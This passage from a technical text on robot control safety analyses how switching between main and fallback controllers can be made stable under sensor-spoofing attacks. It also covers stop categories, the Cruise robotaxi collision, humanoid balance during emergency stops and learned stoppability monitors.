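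With the roles swapped, the state shrinks to 9% of its size every half turn, so frequent switching isn't always harmful. But switching can cause harm even when it's timed without knowledge of the state. If A and B alternate at any fixed interval between about 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, almost every starting state grows.

Testing many regular switching patterns does not, in general, rule out instability. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) reports that a system can be stable under every periodic pattern without being stable under all patterns. For systems with two state variables, such testing is enough in principle, because stability under every constant and every periodic pattern guarantees stability under all patterns. Most robots have far more than two state variables.

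### How long between switches is long enough

Engineers usually look for a switching rate that is slow enough to be safe. In 1999, Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that such a rate exists for any finite set of stable linear controllers. The argument gives each controller its own Lyapunov function V and uses two numbers:

- λ is the rate at which V falls while its controller is active: dV/dt ≤ −λV.
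- μ is the largest factor by which two of the functions can disagree about the same state.

A switch doesn't move the robot, but it changes which function measures the deviation, so the measured value can jump by up to a factor of μ. Between switches it falls exponentially. After N switches in t seconds, this gives:

V(t) ≤ μᴺ · e^(−λt) · V(0)

Let τ be the average dwell time. The number of switches in t seconds is then at most N₀ + t/τ, where the "chatter bound" N₀ allows for an occasional burst. Substituting this for N gives:

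V(t) ≤ μ^(N₀) · e^((ln μ/τ − λ)t) · V(0)

The right-hand side falls over time if the exponent is negative, which means:

τ > ln μ / λ

If μ is 4 and λ is 2 per second, the average dwell time must be longer than 0.69 seconds. Suppose an alarm flips the controller every 0.5 seconds. V falls to 37% of its value between switches, but each switch may multiply it by 4, so the bound on V grows by 47% each time and stability is no longer guaranteed. The robot may still be stable, because the functions may rarely differ by the full factor of 4 at the moment of a switch.

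For controllers A and B, μ is 10 and λ is 0.2 per second, so the limit is 11.5 seconds. This is hardly longer than necessary, because if the controllers alternate every 11.4 seconds, the deviation grows by almost 2% with each pair of switches.

The chatter bound needs care because, with μ = 4, two extra switches in quick succession let the bound on V rise by a factor of 16. For a quadratic V, that means a deviation four times as large. The robot may still settle, but it could hit something first.

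A fixed minimum dwell time corresponds to an average dwell time with a chatter bound of 1. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, give a counterexample in which a dwell time keeps the system stable as a fixed minimum but not as an average. For their parcel robot, Jäger and colleagues suggest an average dwell time as a less restrictive alternative to their fixed one, but they would have to calculate a new value for it.

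Under attack, there is a more basic problem, because the theorem assumes that both controllers are stable. A main controller under an attacker's control isn't. Suppose V grows at a relative rate of at most g during the T seconds that the attacker has control. The fallback must then run long enough to undo this growth and two switches:

fallback time > (gT + 2 ln μ) / λ

If g is 1 per second, hostile control lasts half a second, and μ and λ are unchanged, the fallback must run for at least 1.64 seconds before the main controller may return.

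### How an attacker sets the rhythm

If a robot switches to its fallback controller when an alarm starts and back when it stops, an attacker who can control the alarm can choose when the robot switches. The attacker might trigger the alarm with a burst of false satellite signals, then pause to let it clear. Waiting for several alarms in a row doesn't necessarily prevent this. A detector that runs ten times a second and requires three consecutive alarms can still switch controllers every half second, which is about the worst interval for controllers A and B.

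Delays make the timing of switches harder to control. In *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, Vu and Morgansen derive a stability condition for systems in which both the measured state and the switching signal arrive late. The condition requires an upper limit on the delays as well as a minimum average dwell time. An attacker who can slow down messages inside the robot may therefore break the condition without causing any extra switches.

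If the decision module follows the edge rule and always switches to the fallback before the robot leaves the recoverable set, no pattern of alarms can drive the robot out of that set. This protection requires a correct state estimate and a quick handover. If either is missing, the robot depends on the remedies below, each of which has drawbacks.

### Hysteresis and minimum dwell time

Hysteresis means using a stricter threshold for returning to the main controller than for leaving it. Suppose a parcel robot switches to its fallback when it is 0.63 metres from its path. If it switched back at 0.62 metres, sensor noise alone could make it switch several times a second. If it switches back at 0.1 metres, it has to move about half a metre sideways first, which takes at least a second at half a metre per second. The drawback is that the fallback stays in control for that last half metre, which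 the main controller could have handled.

Hespanha and Morse analyse a version for systems that choose among m controllers. Each controller has a score that rises when its model predicts the robot's motion badly, and old errors fade from the score at a rate r. The system switches only when the current controller's score is worse than the best one by a factor of at least 1 + h. They prove that the average dwell time is then at least:

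ln(1 + h) / (2rm)

With two controllers, a required factor of 2 and r at 0.1 per second, this is 1.7 seconds. A larger h slows switching, but the robot also keeps a worse controller for longer.

Hysteresis prevents rapid switching because a robot takes time to move between the thresholds. An attacker who falsifies the position reading can make it cross that gap instantly, triggering a switch each time the reported position jumps between 0.7 and 0.05 metres. Hysteresis therefore needs to be combined with a timer that the attacker can't access.

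A minimum dwell time is a timer that keeps the fallback in control for a set period after each switch. Jäger and colleagues chose theirs by simulating their fallback almost 1.2 million times from different starting positions and taking the longest time it needed to settle on the path, 12.45 seconds. At the fallback's top speed of 0.5 metres per second, each switch means about 6 metres of slow driving. On a square track with sharp corners, the learned main controller averaged 0.73 metres per second alone and 0.49 with the fallback. The robot was slower but safer with the fallback, since the main controller alone strayed 1.38 metres from the path, beyond the 1-metre limit. On a gently curved track, the fallback barely changed the speed.

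A worst case estimated from simulations can be too low if the simulations leave out harder conditions. The simulations predicted a maximum deviation of 0.68 metres under the fallback, but a robot with the same fallback and a poorly trained main controller deviated by 0.94 metres on the square track, because the simulated paths had no corners that sharp. The true settling time on that track may also be longer than 12.45 seconds.

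Only the fallback should have a minimum dwell time, a period it must stay in control before the robot can switch again. Hespanha and Morse warn that a fixed dwell time can let a nonlinear system diverge completely before the time is up, because the system has to keep using a controller that doesn't work. If the main controller had a minimum dwell time, an attacker could act without interruption until it ended.

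### Matching commands and memory

Many controllers cancel a steady disturbance with an integrator, which keeps a running sum of past errors. Suppose a 0.8-kilogram drone needs 1 newton of extra thrust to counter a downdraught, and the main controller's integrator has built up enough to supply it. If the fallback starts with its integrator at zero, the drone is 1 newton short of thrust and begins to accelerate downward at 1.25 metres per second squared.

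The standard way to avoid a jump in the motor commands at the switch is to set the fallback's integrator so that its first command equals the main controller's last one. During an attack, however, that last command may be the attacker's, and the fallback would then start by repeating it.

The starting value should therefore come from before the attack. Fu, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2024), in *Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection*, suggest saving the controller's memory at regular intervals and keeping enough checkpoints to cover the detection delay. After an alarm, an estimator brings a trusted checkpoint up to date. They also point out a simpler solution, a controller without memory. It causes no such jolt after a restart, but it can't learn to cancel a steady wind.

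Fading from one controller's commands to the other's also softens the handover. During a linear 0.2-second fade, the attacker's commands change the robot's speed by as much as they would in 0.1 seconds of full control, which is about a third of the budget for the cart with a time budget of 0.29 seconds. Fading is therefore better suited to switching back, which isn't urgent.

While the fallback is in control, the main controller's integrator may keep adding up errors that its commands cannot correct. A constant error of 2 metres for 30 seconds adds 60 metre-seconds to the sum, and the main controller would respond to all of it at once when it returns. The system should freeze or reset the integrator when the fallback takes over.

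### One shared Lyapunov function

If both controllers make the same function V fall, μ is 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the minimum dwell time is also zero. As long as both controllers work as designed, no switching pattern can destabilise the robot, even if an attacker completely controls the alarm.

Requiring a shared Lyapunov function limits how engineers can design the main controller. Controllers A and B have no such function, because it would rule out the growth that switching between them produces. Engineers usually have no Lyapunov function for a neural network. They could instead reject any of the network's commands that would make the fallback's V rise, but a robot often has to move away from the fallback's target state to do its work. For example, a drone whose fallback is to hover at a fixed point could not fly away from that point.

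### Latching

A latched fallback, like the 3DR Solo's fail-safe mode, stays active until a person resets it. The robot switches only once per reset, so switching can't make it unstable, but a single false alarm puts it out of service.

A compromise is to let the robot return to the main controller automatically a few times, then latch it in fallback after, for example, the third switch in ten minutes. This also limits chatter. It helps mainly against accidental alarms, since an attacker can still stop the robot with three triggers instead of one. The reset must require authentication, or an attacker could also undo the latch.

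### Handovers that take time

The calculations so far treat the switch as instant, but a fallback may need time to take over. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, accounted for this delay on a full-size autonomous racing car whose main controller followed an aggressive line around the track and whose fallback followed a conservative one. They assumed that the handover took half a second. At 20 metres per second, its top speed in the test, the car travels 10 metres in that time.

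Their recoverable set is a "tube" around the conservative line. The car is inside if:

0.5·e² + 1.5·v² ≤ 1

Here, e is the sideways distance from the line in metres and v is its rate of change. A car moving parallel to the line may be up to 1.41 metres from it, while a car crossing the line may drift at up to 0.82 metres per second. Half of the left-hand side serves as an energy E, so its limit is 0.5. If disturbances are small enough, the fallback keeps the car in the tube and brings it close to the conservative line.

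Waiting until the car reaches the edge would be too late, so the system looks ahead:

1. Both controllers publish their planned paths for the next five seconds, about ten times a second.
2. At 200 points along the main controller's path, the monitor calculates E and the difference G between how fast E would change under the fallback and under the main controller.
3. It looks for the first point at which E + 0.5·G exceeds 0.5. A handover ending there would no longer leave the car inside the tube.
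4. It chooses an earlier moment to switch, weighing the energy, the benefit of switching and a penalty for mismatched commands.

G matters because a fallback can briefly make things worse. If G is 0.2 per second, half a second of handover adds 0.1 to the energy, so the monitor allows an energy of only 0.4.

The car drove for 30 minutes in the rain and switched to its fallback eight times. In one case, the forecast showed a violation in 1.68 seconds, and the monitor scheduled the switch to start in 0.75 seconds. A half-second handover starting then would finish 0.43 seconds before the predicted violation. The median error, measured as the sum of the sideways distance and its rate of change, fell from 0.38 before the switches to 0.04 after the recoveries.

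Berrueta and colleagues also compared a single switch with continuous blending of the two controllers' commands in 20 simulated drone flights past an obstacle of unknown size. Neither method led to a collision. With switching, the drone arrived in 5.2 seconds on average, compared with 6.7 with blending, but it passed closer to the obstacle, at 0.15 metres instead of 0.23.

This is good evidence that a robot can plan its handover in advance, but the tests involved overconfident driving rather than attacks. The forecast comes from the main controller's planner, so an attacker who controls the planner could publish a harmless path and drive a different one. The monitor also checks the measured position against the tube at every update, but if a half-second handover begins near the edge, the robot may be outside the tube by the end. The monitor doesn't act on a predicted violation until it recurs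 in successive forecasts, which delays the response by about a tenth of a second each time.

During an attack, the handover has to fit into the time budget. If the attacker's commands still take effect during a half-second handover, the cart from the budget calculation needs 1.75 metres to stop instead of 0.25, even if the detector reacts instantly. Keeping the fallback running in the background, with its calculations up to date, is probably the easiest way to shorten the handover.

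### Rotating the controllers

Restarting a computer removes an intruder but leaves the robot without control during the reboot. Fu and colleagues avoid this gap by using several controllers on different computers or operating systems. One controls the machine while the others reboot from a clean copy, and they take turns in a fixed order. With n controllers and a reboot time of R, each turn lasts:

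T = R / (n − 1)

Each controller reboots while the others take their turns, so it has just rebooted when its own turn begins. If a reboot takes 1 second, two controllers take turns of 1 second, and 11 controllers take turns of 0.1 seconds. Adding controllers therefore gives an intruder less time per turn.

Suppose the controller works properly for t seconds of its turn, and V falls at rate λ during that time. For the rest of the turn, either the attacker is in control or the system is still authenticating the new controller, and V grows at a rate of up to g. Over one turn, V changes by a factor of e^(gT − (λ + g)t), apart from a limited amount added by disturbances and the attacker's commands. The expected value of V stays bounded if the average of this factor is below 1. If t is the same in every turn, this means:

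t > T · g / (λ + g)

When λ and g are equal, each controller must work properly for more than half of its turn. In Fu and colleagues' first simulated system, λ is 0.18 and g is 1.125, which raises the share to 86%. With 11 controllers, each must therefore work properly for 86 milliseconds of its 100-millisecond turn. Authentication takes another 10 milliseconds, which leaves the attacker less than 4 milliseconds per turn.

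In that simulation, the system went out of control with one controller and stayed bounded with 11. With 11, the average factor was about 1, so the condition was borderline. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system can stay bounded without meeting it.

Adding controllers helps only up to a point, because each turn begins with authentication. With these numbers, the condition fails for 15 or more controllers even when nobody attacks. In a second simulation, six controllers were enough to bring a power generator back to its target. Each turn lasted 0.07 seconds, including 0.05 for authentication, so a working controller was in charge for less than a third of the time. A generator apparently tolerates that, but many drones would not.

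A reboot may fail to remove an intruder, for instance because the stored copy is also infected. The share of controllers where this happens must stay below λ / (λ + g), which is half when λ and g are equal but only one in 11 in the first simulation.

Switching every 0.1 seconds does not violate the dwell-time condition, because the analysis assumes that all the controllers use the same control law and therefore share one Lyapunov function. The controllers run different software on different hardware, which makes them harder to attack together, but they all move the machine in the same way.

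The scheme can also include a detector. After an alarm, the system sends a zero command until the next scheduled switch, so with four controllers the machine could go a third of a second without control. Fu and colleagues treat a false alarm as one more attack, which is correct for the stability calculation. On a drone, zero thrust would be a poor choice, and a simple fallback should fill the gap instead. The scheme also assumes that the sensors report correctly and that nobody can tamper with the switch. Fu and colleagues suggest building the switch from an analogue switch and a very simple processor without external ports.

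### Deciding when to return

The absence of alarms is weak evidence that an attack has ended. Once the robot stops using a falsified sensor or a hijacked controller, the attack no longer affects its motion, so a detector that monitors only motion cannot detect it. The robot should keep reading the suspect sensor without acting on it, and compare its readings with an estimate from the trusted sensors.

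Tests that raise no alarm can lower the probability of an attack. Andersson and Dán's detector raises no alarm in 30% of tests during an attack and 95% without one, so each test without an alarm cuts the odds of an attack to about a third of their previous value. If three alarms have raised the probability to 97%, four tests without an alarm reduce it to 22%, and seven reduce it to less than 1%.

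The same calculation is misleading against a stealthy attack. If the attack causes alarms no more often than normal operation does, a test without an alarm is equally likely with and without the attack, so the result shouldn't change the probability at all. An attacker can also pause the attack and restart it once the robot has returned to its normal controller, so quiet readings show at best that the attack is inactive for now.

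How the robot can get stronger evidence that switching back is safe depends on what the attacker reached. If the attacker hijacked the controller, the robot can reload the controller's software from a trusted copy before reconnecting it. If the attacker sent a false satellite signal, the robot can require the signal to agree with a source that the attacker would have to forge separately, such as a camera that recognises landmarks. The drones that resumed normal flight as soon as they received any satellite signal had no such check, which made them easy to hijack.

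A wrong guess has a cost in both directions, so the earlier rule for choosing a response also works here. If p is the probability that the attack is still going on, M the cost of returning too early and W the cost of waiting one more interval when the attack is already over, the robot should return when:

p < W / (W + M)

If W is 1 and an early return could cause a crash with a loss of 99, the robot should wait until p is below 1%. If the loss from an early return is only 3, because the robot would just switch to its fallback again, 25% is low enough.

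Designers can therefore gain a lot by making a wrong guess harmless. To do this, the software-rejuvenation design by Romagnoli and colleagues hands back control only inside its small inner ellipsoid, which limits both position and speed. After the simulated attack on the propellers, the drone's position was still inside the ellipsoid, but its vertical speed had reached the edge, so the fallback took over until both were back inside.

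The emergency controller by Attar and Lucia likewise hands back control only once the robot is in a small safe region. Both rules depend on correct sensor readings. The racing car has no return rule yet because Berrueta and colleagues certify only the switch to the fallback and leave the conditions for returning to later work.

Even if each early return is harmless, an attacker can exploit repeated returns to keep the robot switching. Doubling the waiting time after each failed return limits this. If the first wait is 10 seconds, the robot would return at most eight times in an hour, compared with up to 360 times if every wait were 10 seconds. But eight well-timed alarms would then keep the robot from its work for almost the whole hour, so the waiting time should have an upper limit and shrink again after a period of normal operation.

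Some robots can't wait that long. A hovering drone with ten minutes of battery left and a four-minute flight home has at most six minutes to decide whether the attack is over, and less if it needs to keep a reserve. After that, it has to end the flight under its fallback controller, whether or not the attack has stopped.

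## Choosing how the robot stops

The designer of a fallback controller has to choose a final state for each kind of robot. A robot arm can cut the power to its motors, but a drone that did this would drop out of the sky, and a walking robot would fall over. The designer also has to work out which sensors, software and power supply the robot needs to reach its final state, because an attacker who disables any of these prevents the robot from reaching that state.

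### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop:

- Stop category 0: the machine cuts power to its motors immediately.
- Stop category 1: the machine brakes under control and cuts the power once it stands still.
- Stop category 2: the machine brakes under control and keeps the power on.

The *Glossary* from Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, describes how category 0 and category 1 stops differ. In a category 0 stop, every joint brakes as fast as possible, so the arm can leave its planned path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path until it stops. The company uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety system has a fault. This is sensible because a category 0 stop works even if the motion software doesn't, so an intruder in that software can't prevent it.

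In a category 1 stop, the arm depends on its controller while it brakes, but a timer can limit how long. *Stop Category*, by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, describes category 1 as a controlled shutdown in which the power goes off after a delay. If the attacker can't reach the timer or the power switch, a hijacked controller can misuse the arm only until the delay ends. An arm that starts from rest and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared would move 25 centimetres during a half-second delay.

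wenglor also states that category 2 may not be used for a shutdown in the event of danger, only for a change of operating mode. The likely reason is that a motor with power can start again if its controller fails or someone hijacks it.

### Final states for different robots

The stable state that a self-driving vehicle is meant to reach after a failure is usually called a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name is misleading. SAE J3016, which defines the term, requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The remaining risk doesn't have to be minimal, so a car stopped in a traffic lane can qualify.

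The table compares what different robots need to reach their final state and to stay in it.

| Robot and final state | Needed to get there | Needed to stay there | Attack that prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with its brakes locked | A working power switch and brakes | Nothing | Reprogramming the safety controller that operates the switch |
| Car stopped in its lane | Brakes | A parking brake | Forged brake commands |
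| Car parked at the roadside | Brakes, steering, cameras or lidar, driving software | A parking brake | Any attack on the sensors or the driving software |
| Drone on the ground | Motors, battery, attitude and height estimates | Nothing | False gyroscope or height readings, forged motor commands |
| Four-legged robot lying down | Leg motors, balance sensors and software, for a second or so | Nothing | An attack on any of these while it lowers itself |
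| Humanoid standing still | Leg motors, balance sensors and software | The same, for as long as it stands | An attack on any of these at any time |

The humanoid is the only robot in the table that still needs a working controller after it has stopped. A drone also needs one while it hovers, but hovering can't be its final state because its battery will run out.

Sabouri rates recovery from a failure as "trivial" for wheeled robots, which can stop where they are, and "impossible" for drones, which will probably crash. The rating for drones seems too pessimistic, since many failures leave a drone able to land. But a single false reading can make a landing go wrong. Two of Amazon's MK30 drones, for example, cut their motors in mid-air because their height sensors indicated they were on the ground.

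### When the attacker wants the drone to land

Even a perfect landing may let an attacker capture the drone, which is one reason Dash and colleagues designed SpecGuard to finish the mission instead. If every alarm makes the drone land where it is, an attacker can choose the landing site without controlling the drone, by timing when to trigger the alarm.

An attacker who controls the drone's satellite positioning can also steer it during the descent. Landing from 60 metres at 1 metre per second takes a minute, during which a false position that moves at 2 metres per second would pull the drone up to 120 metres sideways. Ignoring the satellite signal prevents this, but without another source of position, the drone can't hold its place, and a wind of 3 metres per second could carry it up to 180 metres.

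The objection is strong for a military drone or one with valuable cargo, but weaker for a delivery drone over a town, where losing the drone matters much less than hitting someone. Finishing the mission also keeps the drone in the air longer during an attack. SpecGuard's design assumes that the attacker disturbs only one sensor and can't reach the fallback's software. As a compromise, the drone could store several landing sites that the operator has checked and fly to the nearest one it can find with its trusted sensors.

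### The Cruise collision

Stopping a vehicle and then moving it somewhere safer are separate decisions, and the second can do more harm than the first. This happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, without an attacker. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman reconstructs what followed from an investigation that Cruise commissioned:

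| Time after the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h); its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | The car starts moving again to reach its minimal risk condition at the roadside |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car, which is already pulling over |
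| 5.8 s | The car detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

The car's body blocked its lidar's view of the area where the woman lay. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't recognise what they were. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car chose between staying still and pulling over based on who was involved in the collision, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It chose the wrong response because it had misjudged the impact, although no hardware or software had failed in the ordinary sense.

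The car needed only its brakes for the first stop, but pulling over required accurate information about what was around and underneath it. An attacker could cause the same kind of mistake by falsifying sensor readings, so a car with suspect sensors should stay where it is after a collision. Cruise developed a software update for the 950 affected systems and reported that a car with the update would have remained stationary in this case. When Cruise filed the report on 2 November, only its supervised test fleet had the update. It had already taken its driverless cars off the road and planned to update them before they returned.

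Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving. Even a few seconds' wait would have given them a chance to intervene. But remote staff can be overloaded or out of contact, so the car should stay still if no answer comes. Staying still is also risky, as the reported rear-end collisions in Wuhan show. On a fast road, pulling over is often the better choice if the car hasn't hit anything and its sensors are trustworthy.

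The wrong manoeuvre was also one reason Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet on 26 October, after California's motor vehicle regulator had acted against the company. Another was how Cruise described the crash to regulators. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise initially told some of them that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, without mentioning that it had dragged her.

### Why a humanoid needs power to stop

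A standing humanoid resembles a pole balanced on its end. If nothing corrects it, a small lean grows as follows:

lean(t) = lean(0) · cosh(t/τ), with τ = √(z/g)

Here z is the height of the robot's centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a centre of mass 0.7 metres above the ground, τ is 0.27 seconds, and a lean of 1 degree grows to 10 degrees in 0.8 seconds. This assumes the legs stay stiff. Without power, the knees and hips can give way, so the robot would probably fall sooner.

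Machine safety standards assume that a machine becomes safe when it loses power, but a humanoid is safe only while a working controller balances it. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap" in their study of the humanoid work cell at Siemens.

Stopping too abruptly can also make it fall. To come to rest, a walking robot has to place a foot at its capture point, which lies roughly this far ahead of its centre of mass:

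distance = v · √(z/g)

At 0.5 metres per second, this point is about 13 centimetres away, and at 1 metre per second it is about 27 centimetres away. If a foot already covers it, the robot can stop without taking another step. If the stop command arrives while a leg is swinging forward, the robot has to finish the step first. The stopping time therefore depends on when the command arrives, and Ding and colleagues advise designers to use the longest one.

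### What the Siemens study could certify

The Siemens team divided the stop into detection, evaluation and reaction. In the company's reference design for ordinary machines, a pair of power switches carries out the reaction, with a rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. The three stages together have a rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one dangerous failure every 15,500 years.

The humanoid's chain has no such switches. Established methods can certify its light curtain and safety controller once someone has calculated the installed parts' failure rates. But nobody knows how often the balancing software fails, so the complete stop has no known failure rate and the team claims no safety rating for it.

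They also added up how long the stop takes:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller processes it | 15–40 ms |
| Stop message crosses the wireless link | 30–39 ms measured; watchdog limit up to 192 ms |
| Robot's computer receives it | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

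Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, based on the measured wireless delay. But a message may take up to 192 milliseconds before the watchdog stops the robot, and using that limit raises the total to 1.27 seconds. The part that existing methods can certify takes at most a tenth of a second if the wireless link works normally. The robot spends nearly all the remaining time regaining its balance.

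They don't calculate a safe distance, but they give the standard formula for how far the light curtain must be from the hazard:

S = K·T + C

K is a person's walking speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres per second, and T is the total stopping time. C allows for how far someone can reach in before the curtain reacts. It is 8(d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size in millimetres of the objects the curtain can detect. With T at 1.27 seconds and an assumed d of 30 millimetres, S is about 2.2 metres. A robot walking towards the person at 0.5 metres per second adds another 0.6 metres, and their formula also adds its braking distance. The work area is only 3 by 1.5 metres, so the curtain would have to stand well outside it, or the robot would have to stay far from the open side.

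The team also interrupted the connection in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. But with only 12 trials, the risk of a fall could still be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence). The team left measuring the stopping distance at different speeds to a later study.

Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the humanoid's stop to category 1. But category 1 ends with the power off, and their robot stays powered and standing until an operator resets it. If the robot never cuts its power, the stop looks more like category 2, which wenglor's definition rules out in the event of danger. They acknowledge that the classification depends on whether and when the robot loses power.

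### Estimating the chance of a safe stop

Because the outcome depends on what the humanoid is doing when the command arrives, it would help to know in advance whether it can stop safely. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network called PRISM to estimate this. For a state x, it estimates the following probability:

V(x) = P(the robot reaches its final posture in time, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint-limit violation, if the fallback takes over at x)

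In the final posture, the robot stands upright on both feet with its arms in a default position. The states where V(x) exceeds a chosen threshold form a probabilistic version of the recoverable set.

Nobody can calculate V for a robot with 29 joints, and measuring it on a real robot would mean letting it fall many times. PRISM learns it from simulation instead:

1. The robot performs its task, which is to pick up an object from a conveyor, carry it away and put it down. The system records its states.
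2. A simulator starts from each selected state, runs the fallback and labels the result 1 for a safe stop or 0 for a failure.
3. The network learns to predict the labels. If 80 of 100 very similar states led to a safe stop, its best prediction for such a state is 0.8.
4. The system finds where the network makes its largest errors. It then samples new runs of the task more densely in those regions, and sparsely elsewhere.
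5. It retrains the network and repeats the process.

The last two steps matter because most states are clearly safe, and the network learns little from them. The table compares this focused sampling with even sampling. In tests with the real robot, a Unitree G1, the network evaluated states from five new runs.

| Test and training data | Safe states judged correctly | Unsafe states judged correctly |
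|---|---|---|
| Simulation, before refinement: 715 states | 93.8% | 70.0% |
| Simulation, focused: 7,339 states | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulation, even: 7,212 states | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Simulation, even: 12,564 states | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Real G1, focused: 4,099 states | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Real G1, even: 6,820 states | 77.3% | 93.3% |

Focused sampling is useful mainly because it needs about 40% less data for a similar result. The G1 results are weaker evidence than they may seem, because only the starting states came from the real robot, and a simulator determined whether each stop would have succeeded.

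The network would also interrupt the G1's work constantly. About 35% of the states in its training data were unsafe. If that share is the same in use, more than half of all states would trigger a warning. Out of 1,000 states, the network would correctly flag 332 as unsafe, wrongly flag 194 and miss 21 unsafe ones.

The unsafe states were typically collisions rather than losses of balance. The robot's legs stayed still while its arms or upper body hit something on the way to the default posture, because the fallback had no information about the robot's surroundings. Fixing the fallback would probably help more than improving the network. For instance, the robot could pull its hands back the way they came before raising its arms.

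Falls became a bigger problem when the simulated floor had more grip than in training. The sudden braking tipped the robot over the edges of its feet, and the share of unsafe states that the network detected dropped from 88.8% to 74.7%. A designer would have to test the stop on every type of floor the robot will use.

With a stricter threshold, the network recognised 99.4% of unsafe states in simulation, but only 62% of safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99% of unsafe states meets the risk reduction required for SIL 2, the second of four safety integrity levels. That is too optimistic, because the score comes from simulated states in one task and doesn't account for hardware faults, new situations or errors in the simulator. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on PRISM, conclude that this kind of monitor can reduce the risk but can't support certification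 by itself.

Sun and colleagues leave it to future work to trigger a stop using the network. Such a trigger would have the same weakness under attack as other checks based on the state estimate. The G1 locates itself partly with three cameras, and the risk depends heavily on how close the robot is to the conveyor. Falsifying its position by a few tens of centimetres might be enough to make a dangerous stop look safe.

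### Four-legged robots: recovery by changing gait

PRISM has a single fallback for every state. Sabouri's survey suggests that a four-legged robot under attack should instead choose from several, depending on how it is moving. Possible responses include:

- from a trot, spreading the legs into a wider stance
- from a walk, bracing on three legs
- on stairs, sitting back into a crouch
- from a raised position, lowering itself under control

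Sabouri describes recovery as a sequence of such modes. After detecting an attack, the robot must find a sequence that keeps it safe throughout and brings it to a stable posture within a time limit. Each mode has its own control barrier function, because the safe states depend on which feet are on the ground.

A lean that is safe when a robot has all four feet down may tip it over when two feet are in the air. The robot can therefore safely switch to a new mode only from a state that is also safe in that mode. As with any switching between controllers, a sequence of modes can be unstable even if each mode is stable.

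Timing makes it difficult to stop a trotting robot safely. In a trot with two cycles per second, each diagonal pair of legs is in the air for about 250 milliseconds at a time. If an alarm comes just after two feet have left the ground, the robot can't stand on all four until they land. But Sabouri estimates that a four-legged robot becomes unstable after less than 50 milliseconds of corrupted sensor readings, so it would have to complete the step using a prediction or whatever sensors still seem reliable.

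An attacker can time an attack for when the robot has the fewest feet on the ground, and may be able to predict that moment from video of the robot. On stairs, even a 50-millisecond delay in communication can make a remotely operated robot miss a step.

This is still a research proposal. Sabouri rates the maturity of such recovery methods at about 3 on a nine-level scale, where field use requires at least 7. PID-Piper was tested only on wheeled and flying robots. Another method keeps remotely operated four-legged robots stable despite delays of up to half a second, but it wasn't designed to handle malicious commands.

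### Falling and lowering under control

If the robot can't stay upright, it matters how it comes down. Sabouri cites Zhang and colleagues' 2024 study of four-legged robots, in which a robot in an uncontrolled fall hit the ground about three times as fast as one in a controlled descent. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so the uncontrolled fall had about nine times as much energy. Their system predicted falls 395 milliseconds ahead with 95% accuracy.

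That is just about enough time to react. A body that falls freely from 0.4 metres lands at 2.8 metres per second, and lowering it at a third of that speed takes 0.43 seconds. However, Zhang and colleagues' result doesn't show how well the robot could lower itself during an attack, when its motion sensors might give false readings.

Mungai, Prabhakaran and Grizzle (2023), in *Fall Prediction for Bipedal Robots*, trained a neural network to predict falls caused by sudden, gradual and intermittent faults, and to estimate the time left before the fall. Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai (2025), in *Standing Tall*, ran this method in real time on a robot and reported no false alarms. The robot was standing still in these tests, so they don't cover a humanoid interrupted mid-step.

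### When the balance controller is under attack

Both the Siemens stop and the responses in Sabouri's survey need a working balance controller and accurate sensors, which an attacker may have compromised. For a humanoid with its centre of mass at 0.7 metres, a speed reading that is off by 0.3 metres per second moves the calculated capture point by 8 centimetres, so the robot could put its foot in the wrong place and fall while trying to stop.

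A designer can protect the balance controller from an intruder in the main computer by running it on its own isolated processor. Balancing relies mainly on internal sensors, so the isolated controller wouldn't need cameras or a radio. *Reactive Landing Controller for Quadruped Robots* (Roscia, Focchi and colleagues, 2023) supports this with a controller that lands a falling four-legged robot using only internal sensors. It doesn't need to know the robot's distance from the ground, and in simulation it handled horizontal speeds of up to 3 metres per second.

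Isolation doesn't stop an acoustic attack on the gyroscope, but a legged robot has other ways to measure its tilt. If one foot is flat on a level floor, the joint angles between the foot and the torso show how far the torso is leaning. The forces on the feet must also match the robot's weight and acceleration, so an attacker would have to falsify several sensors consistently. These checks are less reliable on rubble or when a foot slips. If the balance controller is a large neural network, isolating it doesn't prove that it works either.

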